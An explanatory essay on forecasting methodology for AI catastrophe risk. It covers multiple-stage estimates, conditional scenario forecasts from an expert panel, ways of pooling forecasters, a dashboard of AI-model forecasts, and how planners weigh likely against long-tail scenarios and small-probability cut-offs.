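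Silver surely knew that later probabilities should assume success at the earlier stages, but Arbital's explanation is that people find it hard to change their minds enough in response to something they are only imagining. Carlsmith's fifth step could have the same problem. To estimate its probability, he had to imagine a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's strong reasons to prevent it. In that world, humanity would have proved worse at controlling AI than he now expects, so the next failure would be more likely too. Carlsmith lists this difficulty among his cautions.

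Arbital describes several other ways in which the method can produce too low a number:

- Some stages may be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates that the contested party convention in Silver's sixth stage never took place.
- People tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages pushes the total down whatever the subject.
- A sceptic who wants a low number has a reason to list more stages.

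Long chains are particularly sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten steps to get their 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043, an average of about 58% a step. If the average were 68%, the result would be 2%, five times as high.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on Arbital, calls the method of multiplying many stages doomed and recommends that nobody use it. That goes too far, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, however many there are. Carlsmith replies that some outcomes really do require many things to be true, and that a direct guess at the total can hide those requirements. Evidence of bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Yudkowsky had also cited, as an "egregious example" of the multiple stage fallacy, the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people for later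 revival) would work. In his response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk, agreed that people could misuse the method.

Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by redoing his estimate in three steps instead of six, and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would be to give the two versions to different people.

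#### The same mistake in reverse

Soares anticipated a matching objection to his own argument. If survival requires several successes, multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent makes ruin look too likely.

Suppose humanity must clear three hurdles to survive AI. There is a 10% chance that it is competent at handling AI, in which case it clears each hurdle with 90% probability. Otherwise it clears each with 20% probability. Its overall chance of clearing any one hurdle is then 27%, and multiplying that figure by itself for all three gives a 2% chance of survival. The correct figure is 8%, four times as high, because competence at one hurdle usually means competence at the others.

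Soares accepts that the hurdles are correlated, so survival is more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. He is still pessimistic because he thinks the common factor is the world's general competence, which he judges to be low. His main example is the American government's early response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private testing. Adding hurdles to the list can't reduce the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about this competence. His estimate therefore depends mostly on a single judgement, and someone with a higher opinion of governments and AI companies could accept every hurdle on the list and reach a very different estimate.

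### Probabilities close to 0% and 100%

Many people hesitate to give any probability below 1% or above 99%. A questioner can use this to get almost any total from them.

| | 100 independent routes, any one enough | 100 steps, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers | 1% each, so 63% in total | 99% each, so 37% in total |
| The person really believes | 0.1% each, so 10% in total | 99.9% each, so 90% in total |

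Rounding each answer slightly moves the total by 53 percentage points. It makes a long list of routes look more likely than the person believes, and a long chain of steps look less likely. Yudkowsky's criticism of long chains therefore applies equally to long lists of ways AI could go wrong.

A simple precaution is to ask for the total before any of the parts. If someone says 10% for the total and the parts imply 63%, at least one answer has to change. It also helps to combine very rare routes into one group. Letting people answer in odds helps too, because the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 looks more important than that between 0.1% and 0.01%.

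But judging only the total has its own bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough. If a plan has seven steps with a 90% chance each, people may think it will probably work, but its chance is 48%. An aircraft with 2,000 parts that are each 99.9% reliable sounds safe, but there is an 86% chance that at least one part is faulty.

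A person who judges ten 5% routes as a whole may adjust upward from 5% but stop well short of 40%. Estimating each route separately corrects this error but can lead to overestimating each one. Using both methods at least shows how far the two estimates differ.

### Lists that impress by their length

A long list can persuade people even when its later items add almost nothing. Yudkowsky mocks this in one of his options in the Manifold market on good AI outcomes, in which success becomes more likely because reality is so impressed by a long list of ways to succeed. The same criticism applies to lists of disasters.

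The way to test a list is to go through it in order and ask how likely each route is if none of the earlier ones happens. For three routes, the total is

P(at least one) = P(A) + P(B but not A) + P(C but neither A nor B)

A route that restates an earlier one adds nothing to the total probability, because it can't happen if the earlier one doesn't. When routes share a condition, each adds less than the one before. In the example with a shared condition, suppose someone learns that nine of the ten routes have not happened and will not. This is strong evidence that the condition doesn't hold, so its probability falls from 20% to about 2%, and the tenth route's probability falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

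This test also applies to arguments for safety. Carlsmith's six ways to avoid catastrophe pass it because each figure in the last column of his table assumes that the earlier ways have failed. This is why the figures add up to 95% without double counting, and why the sixth way, that losing control might turn out not to be a catastrophe, contributes only 0.3 percentage points. Soares gives no separate probabilities for the items on his list, so a reader who wants to know how much each one contributes has to estimate it.

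## Combining forecasts across scenarios and across forecasters

Ana might think a catastrophe is unlikely if AI improves slowly but much more likely if it improves quickly. Probability theory has a single rule for combining one person's forecasts across scenarios like these into a total. Combining her forecast with Ben's is a different task with several competing rules, which can give different total probabilities for the unlikely scenarios.

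### One forecaster, several scenarios

The rule for scenarios is the *law of total probability*. If scenarios S₁ to Sₙ form a partition, the probability of a catastrophe C is

P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C given S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C given Sₙ)

The total is an average of the conditional probabilities, in which each scenario counts in proportion to its own probability.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects conditional forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute announced it in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and asks them new questions about once a month. In the ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

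According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table also gives the panel's overall forecasts, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

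| Catastrophe by | Median, slow progress | Median, rapid progress | Median, overall | Implied weight on rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

The last column shows how likely rapid progress would have to be if these were the only two scenarios and one person had given all the answers. For 2050, 75% × 1% + 25% × 5% = 2%. This probability should be the same in every row, because both scenarios describe progress up to 2030, whatever the deadline for the catastrophe. The first two rows nearly agree, and the third would agree if the overall median for 2100 were 4% instead of 5%, so the panel's answers are roughly consistent.

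But the experts may give rapid progress less than a 25% chance, because the two scenarios leave out everything in between. Suppose moderate progress carries a 2% risk by 2050. Then a forecaster who gives slow progress 30%, moderate progress 60% and rapid progress 10% also gets a total of 2%, as does one who is certain of moderate progress. The probability of rapid progress could therefore be anything from 0% to 25%.

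Medians cause another problem. The three invented forecasters below believe only slow and rapid progress are possible, and each applies the law correctly.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.95% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Third forecaster | 60% | 2% | 30% | 18.8% |
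| Median | 50% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The last three medians match LEAP's for 2050, so they also imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. None of the three forecasters believes that, and their median probability of rapid progress is 50%.

Using means instead of medians doesn't solve the problem. The average chance of rapid progress is 40%, and combining it with the two average risks gives a total of 5.8%, but the average of the three forecasters' totals is 7.3%. The first figure is too low because the forecaster who most expects rapid progress also thinks it most dangerous. It is safer for each forecaster to work out a total first and for the analyst to combine only the totals.

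The institute followed this order when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It divided each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

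LEAP had asked about the speed of progress directly in its first wave, in 2025, but those answers can't be used as the missing weights either. The panel saw descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the question actually asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description in 2030. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

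A forecaster who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct can treat the chance of a scenario as equal to the expected share of the panel choosing it. If they give rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share is also 23%. But suppose another forecaster gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their expected share is 5% × 80% + 95% × 20%, which is also 23%, so both forecasters give the same answer even though the first thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely.

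Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the wording because it lets the institute score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. After Bouchard and the forum writer titotal pressed the point, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

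It had already agreed to another change. The panel had to choose the description that *best matched* reality, so if AI stopped improving in 2025, that would count as slow progress. Bouchard thought even the slow description was very ambitious, since it included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours. Murphy replied that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

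The similarity between the 23% from the first wave and the 25% implied by the ninth is probably a coincidence rather than confirmation, because one number is an expected vote share and the other comes from rounded medians with the middle case missing.

### Conditional trees

A forecaster can also divide the future by events that people will be able to check soon. In a *conditional tree*, each branch is an answer to a question about an earlier event, and the forecaster estimates the probability of the final outcome given that answer. The Forecasting Research Institute published a report on this method in August 2024. Ana, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, might compare two questions about 2030.

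| Question about 2030 | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Average change in her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an AI system escaped its developers' control for a week? | 10% | 70% | 20% | 9 points |
| Have the US and China signed a treaty limiting AI? | 20% | 21% | 26% | 1.6 points |

Both rows average to 25%, as they must if Ana is consistent. The first question is more informative because the answer would change her forecast much more. An escape would raise it by 45 points, and no escape would lower it by 5. She can extend the tree by asking about the treaty separately on the "escape" and "no escape" branches.

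The difference between two branches is not necessarily the effect of the event. Frightened governments are more likely to sign a treaty, so a treaty would be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. Ana could believe that a treaty would greatly reduce the risk in any given situation and still lower her forecast by only 4 points on hearing of one.

Trees can also help people find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger of AI over the next century. If two such people both expect an escape but only one expects it to end in disaster, evidence about how well people could recover from an escape might bring them closer together, but evidence about how well AI companies secure their models won't.

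### Three ways to pool forecasters

Several people's forecasts for the same list of scenarios can be pooled in three common ways. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the first two as follows, where Pᵢ(s) is forecaster i's probability for scenario s and the weights wᵢ total 1:

- *Linear pooling* takes the ordinary average, w₁P₁(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s).
- *Geometric pooling*, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies the probabilities instead, as P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ, and then scales the results so that they total 100%.

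*Median pooling* takes the middle answer for each scenario. The medians may not total 100%, as in the 2021 survey of AI researchers, so an analyst who wants them to has to scale them too.

Suppose two more forecasters, Gita and Hugo, divide the probability of a catastrophe among three scenarios. They agree on the probability of takeover but disagree on the other two.

| | Takeover | War | Pandemic | War or pandemic |
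|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 60% | 39% | 1% | 40% |
| Hugo | 60% | 1% | 39% | 40% |
| Linear pooling | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Geometric pooling | 82.8% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| Geometric pooling, with war and pandemic merged first | 60% | – | – | 40% |

Gita and Hugo both think there is a 40% chance that the catastrophe would be something other than takeover. Geometric pooling reduces this to 17%, because a low probability from either of them greatly reduces a scenario's pooled probability. The geometric mean of 39% and 1% is 6.2%, compared with an ordinary average of 20%. If one of them had given war 0%, the pooled probability of war would have been 0% whatever the other thought.

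The pooling rule also affects whether the group appears to have a dominant scenario. Gita's and Hugo's forecasts each have an effective number of scenarios of 2.1. Linear pooling raises it to 2.6, and geometric pooling lowers it to 1.8, so the geometric pool is more concentrated than either forecast.

The effect can be just as large with a longer tail. Suppose ten forecasters all give takeover 60%. Each gives 31% to a different favourite among ten other scenarios and 1% to each of the remaining nine. All ten therefore agree that the other scenarios total 40%. Linear pooling keeps that total at 40%, but after scaling the probabilities to sum to 100%, geometric pooling reduces it to 19% and median pooling to 14%.

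Merging the last two scenarios before pooling restores Gita and Hugo's 40%. A survey team that uses geometric pooling can therefore change the result by rewriting its list of scenarios, even if the respondents' own answers show no partition dependence. Medians can change even more. Dana, Eli and Fay each gave 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, so the median is 10% for every scenario but 90% for any two merged into one.

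| Pooling rule | Takeover, three scenarios | Takeover, war and pandemic merged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 33% | 33% |
| Geometric | 33% | 27% |
| Median, scaled to 100% | 33% | 10% |

### Why only linear pooling survives merging

It is no accident that the linear result stays the same. Dietrich and List describe a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981, with two conditions:

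- The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- If all the members give the same probabilities, the group gives them too.

If there are at least three possibilities, linear pooling is the only pooling method that satisfies both conditions. McConway also proved that the first condition is equivalent to requiring the same result whether the analyst simplifies the list of possibilities before or after pooling.

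Let D(x, y) be the group's probability for an event to which Gita gives x and Hugo gives y. If two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities, so D(x + x′, y + y′) must equal D(x, y) + D(x′, y′). If D is never negative, it must therefore be a fixed multiple of x plus a fixed multiple of y. The second condition makes the two multiples add up to 1, so D is a weighted average of x and y.

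The weights must also be the same for every scenario. If we trust Gita about war and Hugo about pandemics, taking 39% from each and keeping takeover at 60%, the total is 138%. Scaling this down to 100% would make the result depend on the list again.

LEAP has used averages when a question asks forecasters to divide probability among all the possible outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts did this for levels of impact AI might have reached by 2040. On average they gave 24% to an impact on the level of agriculture and 11% to a still higher level, comparable to the rise of humans. Because these are averages, a reader can add them to get a 35% chance of at least the level of agriculture, which would not be safe with medians.

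Not everyone accepts that merging outcomes before pooling forecasts should give the same result as merging them afterwards. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors for their probabilities, and also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks he probably is, the man should stop trusting that professor about where Nixon lives. A pooling rule that uses only the answers about New Jersey and California can't take this into account.

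The objection is good, but it is mainly a reason to change the weights. An analyst who finds that one respondent to an AI survey has absurd views about war can give that person less weight on every question, then use linear pooling with the new weights.

### The case for geometric pooling

Geometric pooling has a different advantage. If the whole group learns something, updating each person's forecast before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast afterwards. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*.

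Suppose Gita and Hugo hear news that is ten times as likely before a catastrophic war as before either of the other catastrophes. The table shows the group's new probability of war.

| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Update each forecast, then pool | 48% | 49% |
| Pool, then update | 71% | 49% |

Dietrich and List point out that if a rule's result depends on whether forecasters learn new information before or after their forecasts are combined, someone could manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to reveal that information.

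The 71% does have a sensible explanation, though. Gita thought war was likely, so the news was about four times as probable on her view as on Hugo's. Updating the pooled forecast treats the news as evidence that Gita is the better forecaster, and in effect changes their weights from 50:50 to 81:19. If the group instead updates each forecast first and then pools them linearly with the new weights, it also gets 71%.

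Geometric pooling also works well when evidence rules out a scenario completely. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that the ratios between the remaining scenarios' probabilities stay the same whether people remove the ruled-out scenario before or after pooling. Linear pooling is instead stable when two scenarios are merged. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no pooling formula can be consistent under both merging and updating. Adopting one member's forecast would be consistent under both, but that isn't pooling. The paper also reports that some statisticians think this hardly matters, because a pooled forecast is not any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

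#### Accuracy on yes-or-no questions

Much of the practical support for geometric pooling comes from questions with only two answers. Such questions have nothing to merge, so McConway's theorem doesn't apply. For these questions, geometric pooling means taking the geometric mean of the odds, where an event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion, cites Allard and colleagues for theoretical reasons to use this method and Satopää and colleagues for evidence that it performs well.

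Averaging the probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds give similar answers when forecasters roughly agree, but the answers differ more for small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example to argue for the ordinary average when someone has no idea which expert to trust.

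Geometric pooling is also sensitive to numbers that people find very hard to judge. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey that Bouchard mentions, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Pooling one answer of each kind gives 2.5% with an ordinary average and about 0.006% with the geometric mean of the odds. Geometric pooling's success on questions whose answers mostly lie between 5% and 95% is therefore weak support for using it on rare catastrophes.

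#### Shared and private evidence

On a yes-or-no question, both kinds of average give the group a probability between its members' lowest and highest. Dietrich and List argue that this is wrong if the members have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start with a 1% probability, and each then finds independent evidence that raises it to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so someone who has both should multiply the original odds by 121, which gives a probability of 55%.

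Dietrich and List recommend multiplying forecasters' probabilities, with an adjustment for their shared starting point, when each forecaster has private evidence. They think geometric pooling is more suitable when everyone has the same evidence but interprets it differently. People who forecast AI outcomes are probably closer to the second case, since most of them read the same research, but an expert on nuclear weapons and an expert on machine learning may each know things the other doesn't.

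Linear pooling has the strongest case for a list of AI scenarios. Such a list can be divided in many ways, and linear pooling is the only one of these rules whose combined probabilities don't depend on how it is divided. The average can still hide disagreement, as it does for Dana, Eli and Fay.

### Averages over safe and dangerous worlds

A single forecaster can also be split between very different views. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay published under the name Froolow, Bates argued that an average hides this split when people multiply the probabilities of several steps and are very unsure about each one. The essay's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, but Bates preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

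Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires four steps. Each step has either a 20% or an 80% chance of happening, depending on facts about AI that nobody knows yet, and both values are equally likely. This makes 16 equally likely worlds.

| Steps with an 80% chance | Number of worlds | Risk of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 41% |
| 3 | 4 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6% |
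| 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

The average risk is 6.25%, but 11 of the 16 worlds have a risk below 3%. The five most dangerous worlds account for 82% of the total risk. Someone who hears only the average might picture a moderately dangerous world, but none of the 16 has a risk close to 6.25%. Bates concluded that funders should put much more effort into finding out which kind of world we live in.

The distribution is useful, but it doesn't lower the overall probability. By the law of total probability, a person who can't tell which of the 16 worlds is real should put the chance of catastrophe at 6.25%. The geometric mean of the odds over the 16 worlds gives 2.7%, which is close to the risk in a typical world. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, asked whether a geometric mean over worlds has any meaning that would justify using it as a probability.

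Taking the geometric mean of the odds doesn't seem justified when the worlds are possibilities that a single person is considering. Suppose a passenger thinks a lift is equally likely to be badly damaged, with a 20% chance of falling, or sound, with a one-in-a-million chance. The passenger's overall chance of falling is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 0.05%, which would be dangerously low to rely on. Geometric pooling may be reasonable for several forecasters who have each already averaged over the worlds they consider possible, but it shouldn't replace that averaging.

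The split also depends on the example's assumption that a high chance at one step makes a high chance at the others no more or less likely. If the chances at all four steps were high together or low together, perhaps because they all depend on how competent AI developers are, there would be two equally likely kinds of world, with risks of 41% and 0.2%. The average risk would rise to 21%, and the chance of living in a world with a risk below 3% would fall from 69% to 50%.

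Critics of the essay also objected that it treated the list of steps as fixed, when other routes to catastrophe may not need all of them. Bates agreed that the risk of AI leading to something bad in general was substantially higher than 1.6%, but was less sure that a different model would raise the risk of the particular scenario in the essay.

### A pooled forecast from AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It initially used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The models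 repeat this every week, and the dashboard shows the unweighted median of their probabilities.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | AIRO median | LEAP expert median |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must have averaged 6%. Linear pooling would therefore have given about 5.3% and geometric pooling about 4.5%. Even the geometric figure is more than twice LEAP's 2%, so the choice of rule explains only part of the gap between AIRO and the human experts.

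The models also forecast how the risk would change with faster progress. Each model forecast the best AI system's score on the capabilities index six months later, then estimated the risk if the score were at the 75th percentile of that forecast. This assumption raised the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. The change is much smaller than the one between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, but the two scores are also much closer together than those scenarios.

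The Forecasting Research Institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their performance on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting on questions that later get a definite answer. In July 2026 it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that an AI system had probably reached the level of *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. But the systems it named came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and none is among AIRO's four. The best one combined several models with its own process for finding and filtering information.

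The institute also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also criticises this fixed baseline, though Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that many of the questions concern things like share prices and temperatures, for which AI models have plenty of past data and get quick feedback. AI models don't have such data or feedback for global catastrophes.

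Other questions come from forecasting websites, where a model may be able to find what people have already predicted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can match human accuracy this way without much skill of its own. AIRO's models could also have read LEAP's forecasts, but they evidently didn't just copy them, since their median for 2050 is three times as high.

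Even a perfect test on ordinary questions would do little to show whether 2% or 6% is the better forecast for 2050. An analyst would need well over a hundred comparable events with known outcomes to tell a 2% chance from a 6% chance. AIRO's four models, like the 241 in Kauk's survey, are not independent. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so they may share mistakes that no pooling rule can remove.

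## Deciding between preparing for the likely case and for the long tail

A government has to choose which safeguards to fund whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 2% or 6%. It could spend its whole budget on the most likely scenario, divide it among many unlikely ones, or fund safeguards that help a little against all of them. The right choice depends on how the probability is spread across the scenarios, how much harm each one would do, and how much anyone can do to prevent it.

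### What gives a scenario weight in a decision

The expected benefit of a safeguard against one scenario is

benefit = probability × harm × fraction of the risk removed

If a safeguard works against several scenarios, its benefit is the sum over all of them.

Suppose Ana can either halve the risk of takeover or cut the risk of every scenario by a tenth, but not both. She gives takeover 16% of the probability of a catastrophe, so halving that risk would prevent 8% of catastrophes, while the general cut would prevent 10%. But in her earlier calculation, a takeover would kill eight billion people and each of the other catastrophes one billion. Halving the risk of takeover would save 160 million lives in expectation, compared with 53 million for the general cut.

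The last factor in the formula can reverse the answer again. If the best available safeguard removed only a twentieth of the takeover risk, it would save 16 million expected lives, while a treaty that ruled out Ana's war scenario would save 40 million. Forecasts rarely help with this factor. As Sarma and colleagues point out, we can know that an event has a 20% chance without knowing whether a particular course of action would change that chance.

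Standard tools for setting priorities can also leave out how much preparation would help. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. It strongly recommends risk matrices, which rank risks by their consequences combined with either their likelihood or the vulnerability of the system at stake. Vulnerability is the more useful of the two here because it shows where protection is weak, but a system may be vulnerable because nobody knows how to protect it.

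### Targeted and broad measures

A forecaster might think that, given a catastrophe, one scenario has a 40% probability and twelve others have 5% each. For simplicity, all the scenarios are equally harmful and all the measures cost the same.

| Measure | Catastrophes prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Halve the dominant scenario | 20 |
| Halve one of the twelve others | 2.5 |
| Cut every scenario by a tenth | 10 |

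The safeguard against the most likely scenario is the best one to buy first, even though the other twelve scenarios together hold most of the probability and the effective number of scenarios is nearly nine. This assumes that a world spared one catastrophe doesn't then suffer another.

The broad measure prevents 10 catastrophes out of 100 however the probability is divided. Halving a scenario prevents half of its share, so the broad measure wins once the largest share falls below 20%. In general, a targeted measure is better if

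share of the scenario > fraction the broad measure removes / fraction the targeted measure removes

A broad measure that removed 20% of every risk would raise the threshold to 40%, and one that removed 5% would lower it to 10%. The threshold also falls if the broad measure doesn't work against everything. If the measure has no effect on a catch-all category that holds 20% of the probability, it prevents only 8 catastrophes out of 100, and the threshold is 16%. Nobody can be sure how well a broad measure would work against scenarios that nobody has described, but a targeted measure would help against them only by luck.

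By this test, the average respondent to the 2021 survey of AI researchers should slightly prefer the broad measure, since each named scenario got between 15% and 18%. But that assumes each scenario needs its own safeguard. The median respondent gave 50% to the three misaligned-AI scenarios together, so a safeguard that halved all three would prevent 25 catastrophes out of 100. A planner should therefore group scenarios by the safeguards that work against them. Splitting takeover into six versions doesn't change the value of a safeguard that works equally well against all six.

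Some broad measures prevent catastrophes by blocking a step that many scenarios share, while others limit the damage afterwards. Koessler and Schuett recommend *bow tie analysis*, which maps the causes and consequences of a harmful event along with the controls that could prevent it or reduce its effects. Controls on the consequences are often broad. Stored food, for example, would help after a war, a pandemic or a power failure.

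### Fixed costs and diminishing returns

The first safeguard against a scenario usually does more good than the fifth. Suppose each measure in the example costs one unit of money, and each further unit spent on the same scenario halves the remaining risk.

| Already spent | Halve the dominant scenario again | Halve one of the others | Cut everything by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2.5 | 10 |
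| One unit on the dominant scenario | 10 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Two units on the dominant scenario | 5 | 2.5 | 7 |

The forecaster should spend the first two units on the dominant scenario and the third on the broad measure. So even someone who considers one scenario dominant has a reason to buy broad protection, unless the budget is very small. A rich government and a small charity could reasonably fund different things even if they agree on every probability. The charity should also consider what the government already funds.

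Fixed costs, by contrast, favor concentrating on one scenario. Before a team can reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, it has to hire biologists and learn how laboratories operate. If every scenario has a fixed cost of one unit, a planner who divides 13 units equally among the 13 scenarios spends everything on fixed costs and prevents nothing. Spending all 13 on the dominant scenario would prevent nearly 40 catastrophes out of 100. A broad measure also has a fixed cost, but the planner pays it only once.

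### Ignoring scenarios below a cut-off

A planner might decide to ignore any scenario with less than a 1% chance. If they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% but divide it into forty cases of 0.5% each, they would ignore the whole 20%. A colleague who listed the same risk as one case would still consider all of it.

Splitting a risk into shorter periods has the same effect. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gives the example of a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, which comes to about 63% over a century. Anyone who ignores annual risks below 2% would ignore this one every year.

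People can also overlook a risk when each looks only at their own part of it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that this creates a dilemma for supporters of a cut-off. Suppose a chemical has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each person exposed to it, and is used in 10,000 towns of 1,000 people. Each town has only a 0.1% chance of a death and may decide to ignore it, but about ten people will die across all the towns. The alternative is to apply the cut-off to the whole population over time, including the risks from other chemicals that may come into use. No regulator could do that, so the rule would no longer save any work. An AI company that ignores a small risk at each of several hundred product launches has a similar problem. Koessler and Schuett suggest checklists for routine decisions like these, whose risks may add up.

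#### Why philosophers wanted a cut-off

The idea of treating very small probabilities as zero goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in response to a puzzle about a game. A coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play.

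*Pascal's Mugging* is a modern version of Pascal's Wager. A stranger offers a thousand quadrillion days of happiness in another dimension in return for a little money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the offer is real makes the expected benefit greater than the cost. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to accept every such bargain if the reward is large enough.

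*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines several versions of the cut-off below which probabilities are ignored. Supporters of a cut-off disagree widely about where to set it. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

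Whatever the probability cut-off for ignoring outcomes, an outcome can be divided finely enough that each part falls below it. Kosonen calls this the *outcome individuation problem*. For example, Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century averages about one in five million per hour. Buffon and Condorcet would have to ignore the risk in each hour, and therefore in the whole century. Monton's threshold is lower, so the century would have to be divided more finely to get the same result.

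One way to count outcomes is to treat two as the same if they are equally good. Human extinction on 15 February and on 16 February would still count as separate outcomes, since people would live a day longer in the second, which makes it slightly different in value.

A simple cut-off also works badly when ignoring a risk has no benefit. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints, identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. A rule that ignores this risk rates the paints as equally good, although the safer one is never worse and sometimes better. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* applies the same objection to a version of the rule that ignores abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones.

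#### Repairs and their costs

A planner could use the ignored outcomes only to break ties, which gives the right answer about the paint. Kosonen shows that this still ranks a worse option above a better one in more complicated cases. Another fix is to ignore improbable *states of the world* instead of improbable outcomes, including states in which one's own action would make the difference. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about Kosonen's work, describes a problem with this. Many defence systems could each try to stop an asteroid, each with only a small chance of succeeding. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.5% chance, together they would have a 99% chance. But if every operator ignored chances below 1% and trying had a small cost, nobody would try.

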